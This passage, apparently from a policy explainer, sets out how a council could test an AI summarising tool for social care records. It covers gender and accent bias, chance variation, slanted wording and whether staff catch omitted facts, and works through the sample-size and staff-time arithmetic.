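A council could test a summarising tool on its own closed records before any worker relies on it. It would use the same model, prompt and settings as its staff will, and keep the records on systems it controls. The test below combines Rickman's method with checks on chance, earlier wording, speech and the workers.

| What the council changes | What it compares | What this could reveal |
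|---|---|---|
| The person's gender in 600 records | Share of key facts in each summary | Facts that the model omits more often for one gender |
| Nothing, in a second run of 100 records | The same | How much summaries vary by chance |
| "Says" to "claims" in 100 records | Doubt and blame in each summary | Whether the tool passes on or adds to an earlier writer's slant |
| The speaker in 20 scripted conversations | Misheard words and lost facts | Worse results for some accents or speech impediments |
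| One important fact, deleted from 50 drafts | Share of facts that workers restore | Whether staff really check for omissions |

For an adult's record, the key facts would be what the person can't do, why, and what happens when they try. Two social workers would list them before anyone saw a summary. Other readers would then score the summaries with names and pronouns hidden. If only one summary in a pair suggests that the person qualifies for care, a senior worker should review the pair, since a small average difference can still change the result for someone close to the eligibility threshold.

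The council should choose the largest gap it will accept before it sees the results. Suppose it chooses 2 percentage points, and the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 15 points. With 600 pairs, the standard error is 15 divided by the square root of 600, or about 0.6. The tool would pass an equivalence test at the usual threshold only if the measured gap was below about 1 point. A tool with no real gap would pass about nine times in ten. With 100 pairs, no tool could pass, because the margin of error alone would be larger than 2 points.

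If listing the facts took five minutes a record and scoring took three minutes a summary, the first two parts of the test would take about 115 hours. At Swindon's rate of two and a half hours saved per write-up, the tool would save that much time in 46 assessments. Testing for ethnicity as well would take longer, and a person should check those copies, because changing only the ethnicity label in a family's file can make the file unrealistic.

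A tool that failed on summaries might still be useful for transcription if it passed the speech test. The council could also try a different model or prompt and repeat the test on records it hadn't used before. It would also need to repeat the test whenever the model was updated. If workers restored few of the deleted facts, the council would need to give them more time to check, which would reduce the savings.

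Small councils may not be able to spare the staff for a full test, but if 85 councils use the same product, they don't each need to run one. The Ada Lovelace Institute has proposed a national centre to gather evidence on AI in public services. Such a centre could run the full test once for each version of a product and publish the result. Each council could then check a smaller sample of its own records and how its workers use the drafts.
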